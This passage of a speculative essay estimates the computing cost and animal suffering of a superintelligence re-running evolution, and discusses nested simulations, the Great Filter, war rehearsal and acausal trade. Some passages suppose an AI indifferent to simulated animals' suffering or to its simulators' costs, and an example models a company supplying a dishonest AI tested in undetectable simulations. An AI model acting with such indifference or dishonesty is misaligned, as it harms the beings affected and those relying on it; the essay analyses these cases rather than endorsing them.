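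These replies are convincing about cosmic rays but much weaker against the argument about nested simulations. A world that uses too much computing power is a burden to its simulators, however interesting it is. In the FAQ, Bostrom expects simulators to limit such a world's computing or end the world soon after its demands become excessive, though he notes that they would not necessarily have to end the people in it.

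Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, disputes the premise that running simulations should make you think you are in one. He imagines a real world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. These last worlds create none, so 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds contain no simulations. If you count every world equally, your chance of being in the real one is 1 in 10,101 before you know whether your world contains simulations. Learning that it does raises the chance to 1 in 101, so you are still probably simulated, but about a hundred times more likely to be real than before.

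This weakens the claim that successful simulators should grow more suspicious of their own reality. If simulators delete every world that attempts an ancestor simulation, only a real civilization will ever see one succeed. But that doesn't make trying safe, because a simulated civilization that tried would be deleted before it could conclude that it was simulated.

Greene's argument also depends on what the AI cares about. Margaret loses a great deal if her simulated life ends, but an AI whose only goal concerned the real world would lose almost nothing, because it could do little to advance that goal from inside a simulation. If the −1 in Margaret's table becomes 0, running the program has a positive expected value however small p is.

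An AI that did value its own world could reduce the risk by replaying shorter periods. Greene accepts that a computation with a fixed, predictable size is less dangerous than one that can nest without limit. His example of a safer project is a computer simulating billions of people in euphoria. Ten thousand replays of the years 1500 to 1900 would also have a predictable size, because they would end before anyone in them could build a computer capable of running its own simulation.

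## Re-running evolution to produce intelligence

A re-run of evolution has to produce human brains from simple organisms, whereas a replay of history begins with people who already have them. The AI must therefore simulate huge numbers of insects and worms over hundreds of millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They had human engineers in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a superintelligence.

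### The cost of one run

The fitness function, the test that determines which variants reproduce, usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search. To test a brain, a program plausibly has to simulate it developing, learning and thinking, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom multiply it by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add very little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

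The simulation covers a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and has to finish in one year. It must therefore run a billion times faster than real time:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per neuron per simulated second

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that re-running evolution to produce intelligence would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure is right, but the lower one is too small. Of their models, those that need the least computation treat groups of neurons as a unit. These still need at least one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10^34 FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted the reduction in computation from these models twice.

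The table shows the corrected rates, the total number of operations, and how long a planetary computer would take at 10^42 operations per second.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per simulated second | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP | Time on a planetary computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as a unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 | 0.3 to 3 seconds |
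| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 | 5 minutes |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 | 4 days |
| Many compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 | 12 to 120 years |

The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and they estimated that computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would bring the figure to about 10^31, which would just about reach the low figure they printed but fall a thousand times short of the corrected one.

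### Cotra's evolution anchor

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. She used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI. The evolution anchor assumes that training would take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

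In the passage that Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes, Cotra bases her estimate on nematodes, a group of tiny worms:

10^21 nematodes × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She ignores larger animals because they don't change the total much. Even today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform slightly less computation than the nematodes, and there were no humans for most of evolutionary history.

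Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than the one Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for very simple neurons. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, so the worms in her estimate have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, about thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assume. She also assumes about 33 operations per second for each neuron, while their simple model uses 1,000, another factor of thirty. The remaining factor of three comes from the length of time. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago and rounds down to 10^16 seconds, while Shulman and Bostrom use a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds.

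The two estimates are close, considering how rough the inputs are. A better count of real animals could settle how many neurons to include, but not how much computation to allow for each one.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check Cotra's figure using energy. They describe converting the solar energy that Earth receives into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gave them upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both below Cotra's estimate. But these bounds look far too low for the method they describe. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a brain that does 10^15 operations per second uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, 10^16 seconds of sunlight would power nearly 10^47 operations. Their bounds must depend on some further restriction, so they are weak evidence that Cotra's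 figure is too high.

### What simulated brains cost today

Neuroscientists have now run simulations large enough to compare with the assumed amount of computation per neuron. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. GeekWire reported that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, and that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate.

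*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the Fugaku simulation's speed at about 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second. If the simulation ran at that speed for 32 seconds, it used about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second, about twice Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure. At that many operations per neuron, re-running evolution once would take about 8 × 10^51 FLOP, or 260 years on a planetary computer.

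Simpler neurons also take more computation in practice than the estimates suggest. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a run on the K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion simple neurons. At the machine's 10^16 FLOPS, that was enough time for 13 billion operations per neuron.

Most of that capacity was probably idle, since the Fugaku run used less than 2% of the machine's peak speed. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, at 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1% of their processors' theoretical peak. Simulated neurons send one another many tiny messages, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now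 memory and the connections between chips, not raw processing power. A planetary computer rated only by its operations per second might therefore take much longer than the table suggests.

Insect brains are more relevant to a re-run than mammal brains because it would contain far more insects. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain models built from this wiring reproduce the known behaviour of particular circuits. A single graphics chip can now simulate an insect-scale nervous system. But simulating all the world's insects at one chip each would take ten quintillion chips, and the experiment would last a billion years if it ran in real time.

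These models also leave out things that evolution would probably need. The simulated mouse cortex cannot rewire its own connections, and the synapses in Feng and colleagues' model never change, so neither can learn as an animal does. Adding learning would require more computation. But a re-run does not have to copy a real brain, so it avoids the shortage of data that holds neuroscientists back. It needs only a simulated neuron from which selection can build something intelligent, and nobody knows how simple that neuron could be.

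### Simulating the surroundings

Cotra's estimate and Shulman and Bostrom's both leave out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals live in. Sempere objects that a program can't compute how an animal's neurons will fire without also computing what the animal sees and touches. A program that learns to play Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as do its own calculations.

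Sempere does not estimate the extra computation, but gives two examples of what a simulated world might need. The video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and a supercomputer built for weather forecasting provides 6 × 10^16. Either would be negligible next to the 10^25 operations per second that Cotra's nematodes need, which is over a hundred million times what the weather computer provides.

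The computation needed to simulate the environment would matter if every animal needed its own detailed surroundings. If simulating the soil around each nematode took 10,000 operations per second, the total would double. If it took a billion, the total would be 100,000 times higher. Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere quotes, thinks that an extra 10% would be within the estimate's margin of error, while a factor of ten billion would be disastrous for it.

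Shulman and Bostrom consider letting simulated creatures control robots in the real world, which would avoid the need to simulate realistic physics. But the robots would have to move in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

### Why Earth's one success says so little

All these figures are for a single run, which might not produce intelligence. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't show that it would probably succeed again, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman makes this point in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* by comparing intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. We could easily have found ourselves on a planet without sonar, so its presence here suggests that it is not extremely hard to evolve.

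Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities, that intelligence evolves on most planets with life or that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. A superintelligence is in the same position, because evolved creatures built it or built its predecessors.

The computing needed to produce intelligence by re-running evolution depends on how often a run succeeds. If one run in ten succeeded, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one success. If only one in 10^1000 did, no physically possible computer could do enough runs.

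Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. If the class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding this out is not evidence about how easily it evolves. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

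Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under self-indication, you should have thought tails 100 times as likely before learning your room, because 100 times as many people exist after tails. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

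Applied to evolution, self-indication multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve by something like 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. It is hard to trust a principle that can settle a biological question with so little biological evidence. Another reason for doubt is that the same principle makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, provided you initially gave this any chance above zero.

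Without the self-indication assumption, the best evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from the details of Earth's history. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved impressive intelligence separately from humans. The last ancestor humans shared with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they need not find that other animals did too, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to an octopus or a crow is not extremely unlikely. They don't show that nervous systems are easy to evolve, since all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. The step from a crow's abilities to a human's could also be very hard.

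The timing of human evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps" in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If there are n such steps and the planet is habitable for a time T, then among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share where it has evolved by time t is about

(t / T)^n

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence took one hard step, 80% of the planets that succeed would have done so by the same point. With seven hard steps, 21% would have, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. With twenty, only about 1% would have, so there were probably no more than a handful of hard steps.

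However, while the timing limits the number of hard steps, we can infer almost nothing from it about how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. Even a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would be consistent with Earth's history.

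A re-run would avoid this problem because the AI would also see the failures. If 10,000 runs produced no intelligence, the AI could be about 95% confident that the chance of success per run was below 0.03%, at least in worlds like those it had simulated.

### What a superintelligence would want from a re-run

In 2012 it was reasonable to ask whether engineers might have to evolve an AI. By late 2026 AI companies had built very capable systems by training neural networks on data, without replaying evolution. AI researchers still use evolutionary methods, but at a tiny fraction of the scale that replaying evolution would require.

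*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, attributes the progress since 2020 to larger training runs and better algorithms. The language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the review gives the growth in training computation since then as about 3.6 times a year. Six years at that rate would bring the total to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still hundreds of trillions of times smaller than Cotra's evolution anchor. (The review gives the anchor as 10^45, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

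These systems learned largely from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved, so they do not show that intelligence is easy to evolve. A superintelligence trained this way would still not know how often evolution produces intelligence. It might re-run evolution to find out, and so to estimate how common aliens are, but it would be unlikely to do so to obtain another mind.

This change of purpose means a re-run needs more computation, because many of the shortcuts that Shulman and Bostrom suggest are available only to an engineer. Much of natural selection acts on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Bigger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. An engineer could avoid all this by breeding creatures in an artificial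 world that selects for abstract reasoning through gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and say they have no good way to choose between these figures.

An AI that simulates evolution to estimate how often intelligence evolves in nature can't reward intelligence directly, because that would change the answer. It may also have to include parasites and the disadvantages of large brains. It could safely skip simulating some fatal mutations if it knew in advance that they were fatal.

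Metabolism is a harder case. An engineer can ignore it because computers run on electricity and do not need cells, but an AI that started its simulation with simple animals would leave out the origin of complex cells, which may have been one of the hard steps. Starting earlier could take far more computation. The world contains about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms. Simulating that many for three billion years, at only one operation per second each, would take about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as the entire run with very simple neurons.

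The AI could save more computation by dividing evolution into stages. Suppose intelligence requires three unlikely steps, and each happens in one run in a thousand. Only one complete run in a billion would succeed. But if the AI did 10,000 runs of the first stage, it would get about ten successes. It could copy these to start 10,000 runs of the second stage, then do the same for the third. It could then estimate the overall chance of intelligence from 30,000 partial runs. It would also simulate far fewer animals, which matters because some of them might suffer.

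This method works only if the AI carries forward enough different successes. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the first nervous system to appear on a planet might be unable to evolve into a human-level brain, yet still prevent a better one from evolving. If all ten survivors of the first stage had nervous systems like that, the later stages would always fail, and the AI could wrongly conclude that intelligence almost never evolves.

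## The animal suffering a re-run of evolution would contain

A faithful re-run of evolution would simulate hundreds of millions of years of animals hatching, competing and dying. In an essay on future suffering that includes this experiment, Tomasik expects most of the simulated animals to die painful deaths soon after birth. This expectation comes from arguments about real wild animals, which the philosopher Oscar Horta has set out in most detail. Tomasik (2014) adds that biologists might run such worlds to study how evolution works, and that animals with lifelike digital brains would suffer when predators ate them.

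### Why most of the lives would be short

Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, starts from a standard equation for the growth of a population:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they would multiply if nothing held them back, and K is the largest population their environment can support. When N reaches K, growth stops. From then on, each pair leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed, however many eggs it lays.

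If a female fish lays a million eggs in her life and the population is stable, two of the eggs become breeding adults. Many of the rest never hatch, or die before they can feel anything. For cod, Horta makes the deliberately cautious assumptions that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one in ten chance young fish can feel, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. On those assumptions, the million eggs lead to an expected 100,000 seconds of suffering, or about 28 hours, for every two fish that grow up.

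Horta applies the same assumptions to the cod in the Gulf of Maine, with a million adults that each lay two million eggs. One spawning then produces more than 6,300 years of suffering. (Only females lay eggs, so the figure should be about half that.)

Biologists call this way of reproducing r-selection, after the r in the equation. Animals such as elephants follow the opposite strategy, K-selection, and put a lot of care into a few young. Horta points out that r-selection is the rule among invertebrates and common among fish, amphibians and reptiles. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs. Most of the young that live long enough to feel anything starve or are eaten before they experience much that is pleasant. People tend to overlook this because they picture wild animals as large adult mammals.

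### How many creatures could suffer

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Nearly all of them were microbes, which have no nervous systems. The low figure cannot be right if it includes microbes, because about 5 × 10^30 are alive now. At one generation a year for three billion years, a population of that size would produce 1.5 × 10^40 microbes, slightly more than Baum's high figure.

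The number of animals that could suffer is far smaller and depends on which animals can feel. The table uses Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects and Cotra's 10^21 nematodes, and assumes 10^15 vertebrates, nearly all of them fish. It also assumes that the average animal lives for a month, including those that die young, and that each group has existed for 400 to 500 million years.

| Animals that can feel | Alive at any time | Lives in one run |
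|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates only | 10^15 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Vertebrates and insects | 10^19 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Vertebrates, insects and nematodes | 10^21 | 6 × 10^30 |

Adding insects multiplies the number of lives by about 8,000, so it matters a great deal whether they feel pain. Recent experiments have made it harder to maintain the common assumption that they don't. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) reports that bees protect themselves after a harmful stimulus in a way that requires the brain. Bees, wasps and ants already met four of eight criteria researchers use to judge whether an animal feels pain: they have sensors for damage, have brain regions that combine information from the senses, weigh harm against reward, and learn from bad experiences. Self-protection is a fifth, which is enough for "strong evidence for pain" under that scheme.

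In 2026, *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* described two signs of chronic pain in ants: reacting to harmless stimuli as if they were harmful, and overreacting to harmful ones. In *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser*, Bergstrøm (2026) reports that crickets also reacted as if in pain when researchers singed their antennae. That November, 126 academics and professionals asked the British government to set up a clear process for reviewing such evidence. In *Breaking News*, Veit (2026), one of the signatories, writes that evidence of sentience in certain insect groups is mounting.

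All these experiments leave room for doubt, because an animal can detect damage and respond to it (nociception) without feeling anything. They are also most informative about insects with fairly large brains. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and *Honeybee Sentience* (2025) compares the part of its brain that handles learning to the associative cortex of vertebrates. Many smaller insects have only a few thousand neurons. But if 1% of insects could feel pain, those insects would still outnumber vertebrates a hundred to one.

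### Whether suffering would outweigh enjoyment

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to show from evolutionary theory that suffering must predominate. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, treats feelings as something that evolution has to pay for, for instance with the energy that a brain needs to produce them. Suppose n animals die without breeding for every one that breeds. The breeder gets an amount of enjoyment E, and each animal that fails gets an amount of suffering S. Selection favours a large difference between how success and failure feel, because the difference motivates animals to succeed, but it has a limited budget M:

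maximize E(C_E) + S(C_S), where C_E + n × C_S = M

C_E is the cost of one breeder's enjoyment and C_S is the cost of one failure's suffering. Suffering is expensive because n animals have to be capable of it for every breeder. At the best division of the budget,

n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

which means that a little more spending on a failure's suffering must produce n times as much feeling as the same spending on a breeder's enjoyment. If returns diminish, each failure therefore suffers less than each breeder enjoys. Ng thought that this reduction was too small to make up for the larger number of failures, so that total suffering, nS, would exceed E.

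Twenty-four years later, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) showed that this last step was wrong, because the result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose that feeling grows as the cost raised to some power a, and that ten animals fail for every one that breeds. If a is 3/4, a breeder's enjoyment is 1,000 times a failure's suffering, and total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering. If a is 1/4, a breeder enjoys only about twice as much as each failure suffers, and total suffering is more than four times total enjoyment. The totals are equal when a is 1/2. Nobody has measured the real curve, so Groff and Ng conclude that we cannot determine from the theory whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

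They also try a logarithmic curve, because perception often works that way. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. On this curve, animals that can feel more intensely are more likely to suffer on balance.

The logarithmic version has worse implications for species with huge broods than Groff and Ng's discussion suggests. When n is very large, suffering predominates if the budget per animal is above a certain threshold. Below the threshold, their formula gives the failures negative suffering, which is impossible. The natural reading is that selection would give those animals no capacity to suffer. So on this curve, the million-egg fish's young that die either feel nothing or suffer more in total than the survivors enjoy.

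Browning and Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that wild animals may well have good lives on balance. Predators usually kill quickly, since prey that is still alive might escape. Fear can also dull pain. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to it, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Hunger feels bad, but eating feels good, and animals may also enjoy exploring, playing or simply being alive. A young animal that dies early may have had some of these pleasures. Its consciousness may also be dimmer than an adult's, especially if early death is mostly a matter of luck. An animal that can do nothing to avoid death gains little from a capacity to suffer that takes resources to maintain.

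Even if most individuals had bad lives, Browning and Veit add, the survivors might enjoy enough to outweigh them, because they live so much longer. They illustrate this with Horta's cod. Two million eggs produce about 2.3 days of suffering, which they rate at the worst possible intensity, 100 out of 100. The two survivors live for 16 years each at a barely positive 0.1. Browning and Veit say that pleasure wins by a factor of more than eight, although their inputs give a factor of about five:

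(2 × 5,840 days × 0.1) / (2.3 days × 100) ≈ 5

A bigger problem is that Horta's two million eggs come from a single spawning, and Browning and Veit treat them as a female's lifetime total. If she spawned ten times, there would be 23 days of suffering, outweighing the survivors' pleasure by about two to one. But if the survivors' lives rated 1 out of 100 instead of 0.1, pleasure would again be greater, by about five to one. The calculation cannot establish either view because its result depends so heavily on these assumptions. Horta's argument does show that most sentient animals in r-selected species probably die young, but it does not show that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment. Browning and Veit themselves say that only measurements of real animals could settle the question.

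A simulation might not have the same balance of suffering and enjoyment as nature. In Ng's model, suffering is limited because feelings use up an animal's resources. If an AI saved computation by leaving out metabolism, feelings might no longer use up resources, and selection could make them more intense than those of real animals. The AI could avoid this by deducting the energy each animal's brain would use, without simulating the chemistry. Even if enjoyment exceeded suffering, the run could still contain a vast amount of suffering.

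### Whether evolution could run without pain

Natural selection requires only that organisms vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that some variants reproduce more than others. A genetic algorithm meets these conditions by copying some files and deleting the rest. Shulman and Bostrom note that a program could plausibly test a creature's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its brain for a whole lifetime. An engineer who only wanted to breed an AI would therefore not need to simulate starving animals.

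An AI studying how often intelligence evolves in nature cannot take that shortcut. Its simulated animals need some way to detect injury, avoid it and learn from it. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, so removing pain without replacing it would change which animals survived.

The AI might try to keep the signal that makes an animal avoid damage and remove only the feeling of pain. Whether this is possible depends on what pain is. If pain is separate from the processing that produces avoidance, the AI could in principle leave it out and get the same behaviour. But if a program that does everything pain does in the brain is thereby in pain, the AI would have to use a different program. The view that implies the simulated animals have feelings also implies that those feelings are hard to separate from the computation, which is a problem for anyone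 hoping to make the experiment painless.

The AI could also make injury feel less pleasant than safety without making it feel bad. The animals could then make the same choices as animals that feel pain, at least at first. But they would keep evolving, and if real pain helped them survive, mutations could bring it back. The AI would have to block those mutations, which might affect what else evolved.

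It would be easier to remove the pain of dying. Once an animal is certain to die without breeding again or helping its young, its feelings can no longer affect which genes it passes on. The AI could then stop simulating its brain and leave an unconscious body for the predator to eat. This would not change evolution much, provided the AI did not do it to animals that might still have escaped. Surviving animals would still feel hunger and fear, which affect how they behave and therefore what evolves.

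The AI could go further and choose survivors at random instead of simulating early deaths. If all million eggs had the same chance of survival, it could pick two and never simulate the other 999,998 as living fish. This loses nothing when death is pure luck, and Browning and Veit think that is also when the young have the least use for feelings.

Much of natural selection may take place among the young, so the AI has to know how much genes affect their survival. Suppose a mutation raises a young fish's chance of escaping an attack from 50% to 51%. The AI could simulate about 20,000 attacks on fish with the mutation and 20,000 on fish without it, which would put the expected difference at two standard errors. It could use the results for every later fish with the same genes. It would have to repeat the tests as predators evolved, and it could miss the effects of rare, untested combinations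 of genes. To check the method, the AI could run a hundred histories in full and compare them with a hundred that used the measured survival rates. If they matched, it could run the remaining 9,900 of its 10,000 histories using only those rates.

### Whether an indifferent AI would take the trouble

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni argues that simulators might leave the suffering in by default, either to keep the simulation accurate or to save time and effort. An AI that placed no value on the animals' welfare would have no reason to test whether a painless version gave the same results. Every change it made could introduce an error, and it might find it easier to copy nature than to work out which parts it could omit.

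On the other hand, detailed simulation of animals that die in infancy wastes computation. Even an AI that cared only about its results would want to use as little computation as possible on animals that contribute nothing to those results, so it might remove many painful lives just for efficiency.

How much computation the AI would save by leaving out the young that die early depends on the size of their brains and how long they live. Suppose 100,000 of the million eggs hatch and the young live for an average of three days. If their brains take 1% as much computation as an adult's, together they use as much as one adult would in 3,000 days. The two survivors, at 16 years each, use as much as one adult would in 11,680 days. The young that die early would make up nearly all the lives but only about a fifth of the computation. If their brains took 10% as much as an adult's, they would account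 for nearly three-quarters of it, and the AI would have a much stronger reason to leave them out.

Efficiency is therefore an unreliable protection for the animals. An AI trying to save compute would skip lives that take a lot of it and provide little information, whether or not those lives are painful. It would have no reason to skip an infant whose tiny brain takes almost no compute to simulate, and it would have a reason to keep any suffering that affects which animals survive. An AI that cared even slightly about the animals could remove much more suffering, starting with the agony of those that are certain to die.

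## Simulating alien civilizations and rival superintelligences

An AI could simulate evolution many times to estimate how many other civilizations exist, and so how many rival superintelligences. It might also want to know what those rivals value and whether to expect a war or a deal. Several writers think the AI would have reasons to simulate even rivals so far away that no signal will ever reach them.

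### Locating the Great Filter

*Once we can see them, it's too late* describes the long-standing puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, even though organic molecules and planets at a suitable temperature seem to be everywhere and aliens have had billions of years to get ahead of us. In 1998 Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever step makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilization that spreads through space.

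The suggestion that aliens destroy themselves in nuclear wars or prefer to stay at home explains their absence only if practically all of them do one or the other. If a million civilizations had arisen in our galaxy and 99.9% of them failed to spread, a thousand would still have spread.

A superintelligence would want to know where the Great Filter is, meaning which step stops most planets from producing a spacefaring civilization. If life rarely gets beyond microbes, the AI has few rivals. If many species become intelligent and then die out, whatever kills them might threaten the AI too. The absence of visible aliens is consistent with both possibilities, so Tomasik imagines a superintelligence simulating evolution on various kinds of planets to find out which extraterrestrials exist.

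Most of these runs might fail, but failures are also informative. If each run produces a civilization with probability p, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The AI can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose the galaxy has 10 billion planets like the simulated ones. After 10,000 failures, the AI could conclude only that no more than three million of them had produced civilizations. It would need 30 billion failures to bring that limit down to one. With very simple neurons, a planetary computer takes five minutes per run, so it would need about 285,000 years to complete them all. A million such computers could finish in under four months. But if the observable universe has 10^21 suitable planets, the same million computers would need 29 billion years, about twice the universe's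 present age, to bring the limit down to one civilization.

The AI would do better to concentrate on the rare paths that lead to intelligence. Running evolution in stages, each starting from the successes of the last, is one way to do this. Another is importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose intelligence requires a mutation that occurs naturally in one run in a million. The AI forces it to occur in half of 10,000 runs, and 200 of those 5,000 runs go on to produce intelligence. Since the mutation was 500,000 times as common as in nature, each success counts for only 1/500,000. The estimated chance per natural run is

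200 / (500,000 × 10,000) = 4 × 10^−8

Without this method, the AI would need about 25 million runs to expect one success. But to use the method, the AI has to know which mutation to force, and it will underestimate the chance of intelligence if there are other routes it has not thought of.

The amount of suffering in the failed runs depends on where the filter is. If life usually stalls before nervous systems appear, billions of runs could fail without producing any animal that can feel. If the filter comes later, every failed run contains hundreds of millions of years of animal life, and perhaps the violent end of a civilization. Runs that begin with simple organisms cannot detect a filter at the origin of life, so the AI would have to study that step by simulating chemistry, which involves no minds.

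To predict what aliens are like, the AI needs simulations that produce civilizations. A few hundred civilizations would be enough to estimate roughly how many keep their agreements, for example. Many more would add little unless the AI was interested in very rare kinds of civilization.

### Rehearsing a war

Tomasik suggests that AIs in conflict might use a much improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. The program treats the possible moves as branches of a tree. It picks a branch, plays the game out quickly to the end, records who won and starts again. A common version of the method chooses which move to try next by finding the highest value of

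w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is how many times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those games it won, N is how many times it has tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried.

The soldiers in a strategy game such as *Total War: Rome II* are very simple programs. Tomasik argues that an AI planning a real war would need to simulate battles in much more detail to get accurate results, and that these simulations would matter far more morally. If the AI considered ten options at each of six decisions, there would be a million possible wars. Simulating each one once with a million conscious combatants would create a trillion minds.

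However, some of the best game programs no longer play games out to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, used a neural network to judge who was winning. A military planner that could do the same would not have to simulate the rest of the war. Tomasik also expects something better to replace tree search, but thinks planning will probably always involve some kind of simulation. In a war fought by machines, the AI would need to model their weapons and decisions, but might not need to model feelings. It would have more reason to simulate conscious people if their fear or loyalty could change the result.

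The AI might also simulate the enemy's decisions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and see what it will do. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator benefits.

When the obstacle is a lack of trust, simulation can help both players. In one example, Alice has $100,000, and a company offers her an AI to manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it is dishonest, the company takes everything. Without simulation, Alice does not hire the AI. If she can pay $7,000 to test it in a simulation that it cannot detect, there is an equilibrium in which the company supplies a dishonest AI 7% of the time and Alice runs the test five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

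Alice would not run more tests if they were cheaper. At $1,000 per test, the company would cheat only 1% of the time, and she would still test five times out of six, because at that rate cheating and honesty pay the company equally well. A superintelligence with enormous computing power might therefore not simulate everyone it dealt with. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which the option to simulate makes both players worse off, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps some privacy.

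### Bargaining with an agent out of reach

Some superintelligences might have to bargain without any contact. In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a newly created AI spends its first milliseconds negotiating its surrender to an older superintelligence it has never met. It reasons that only one superintelligence in the universe can be the oldest, so an older one very probably exists. This is an example of acausal trade, in which agents cooperate although neither can affect the other.

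Suppose agent A wants as many forests as possible anywhere in the universe, and agent B wants as many diamonds as possible. They live in galaxies that can never exchange a signal. Each has a planet that is better suited to the other's goal than to its own. If an agent uses its planet for the other's goal, it loses 1 unit of what it values and the other gains 3. If both do this, each gains 2. But each would gain 3 by keeping its own planet while the other gave, and neither can check what the other has done.

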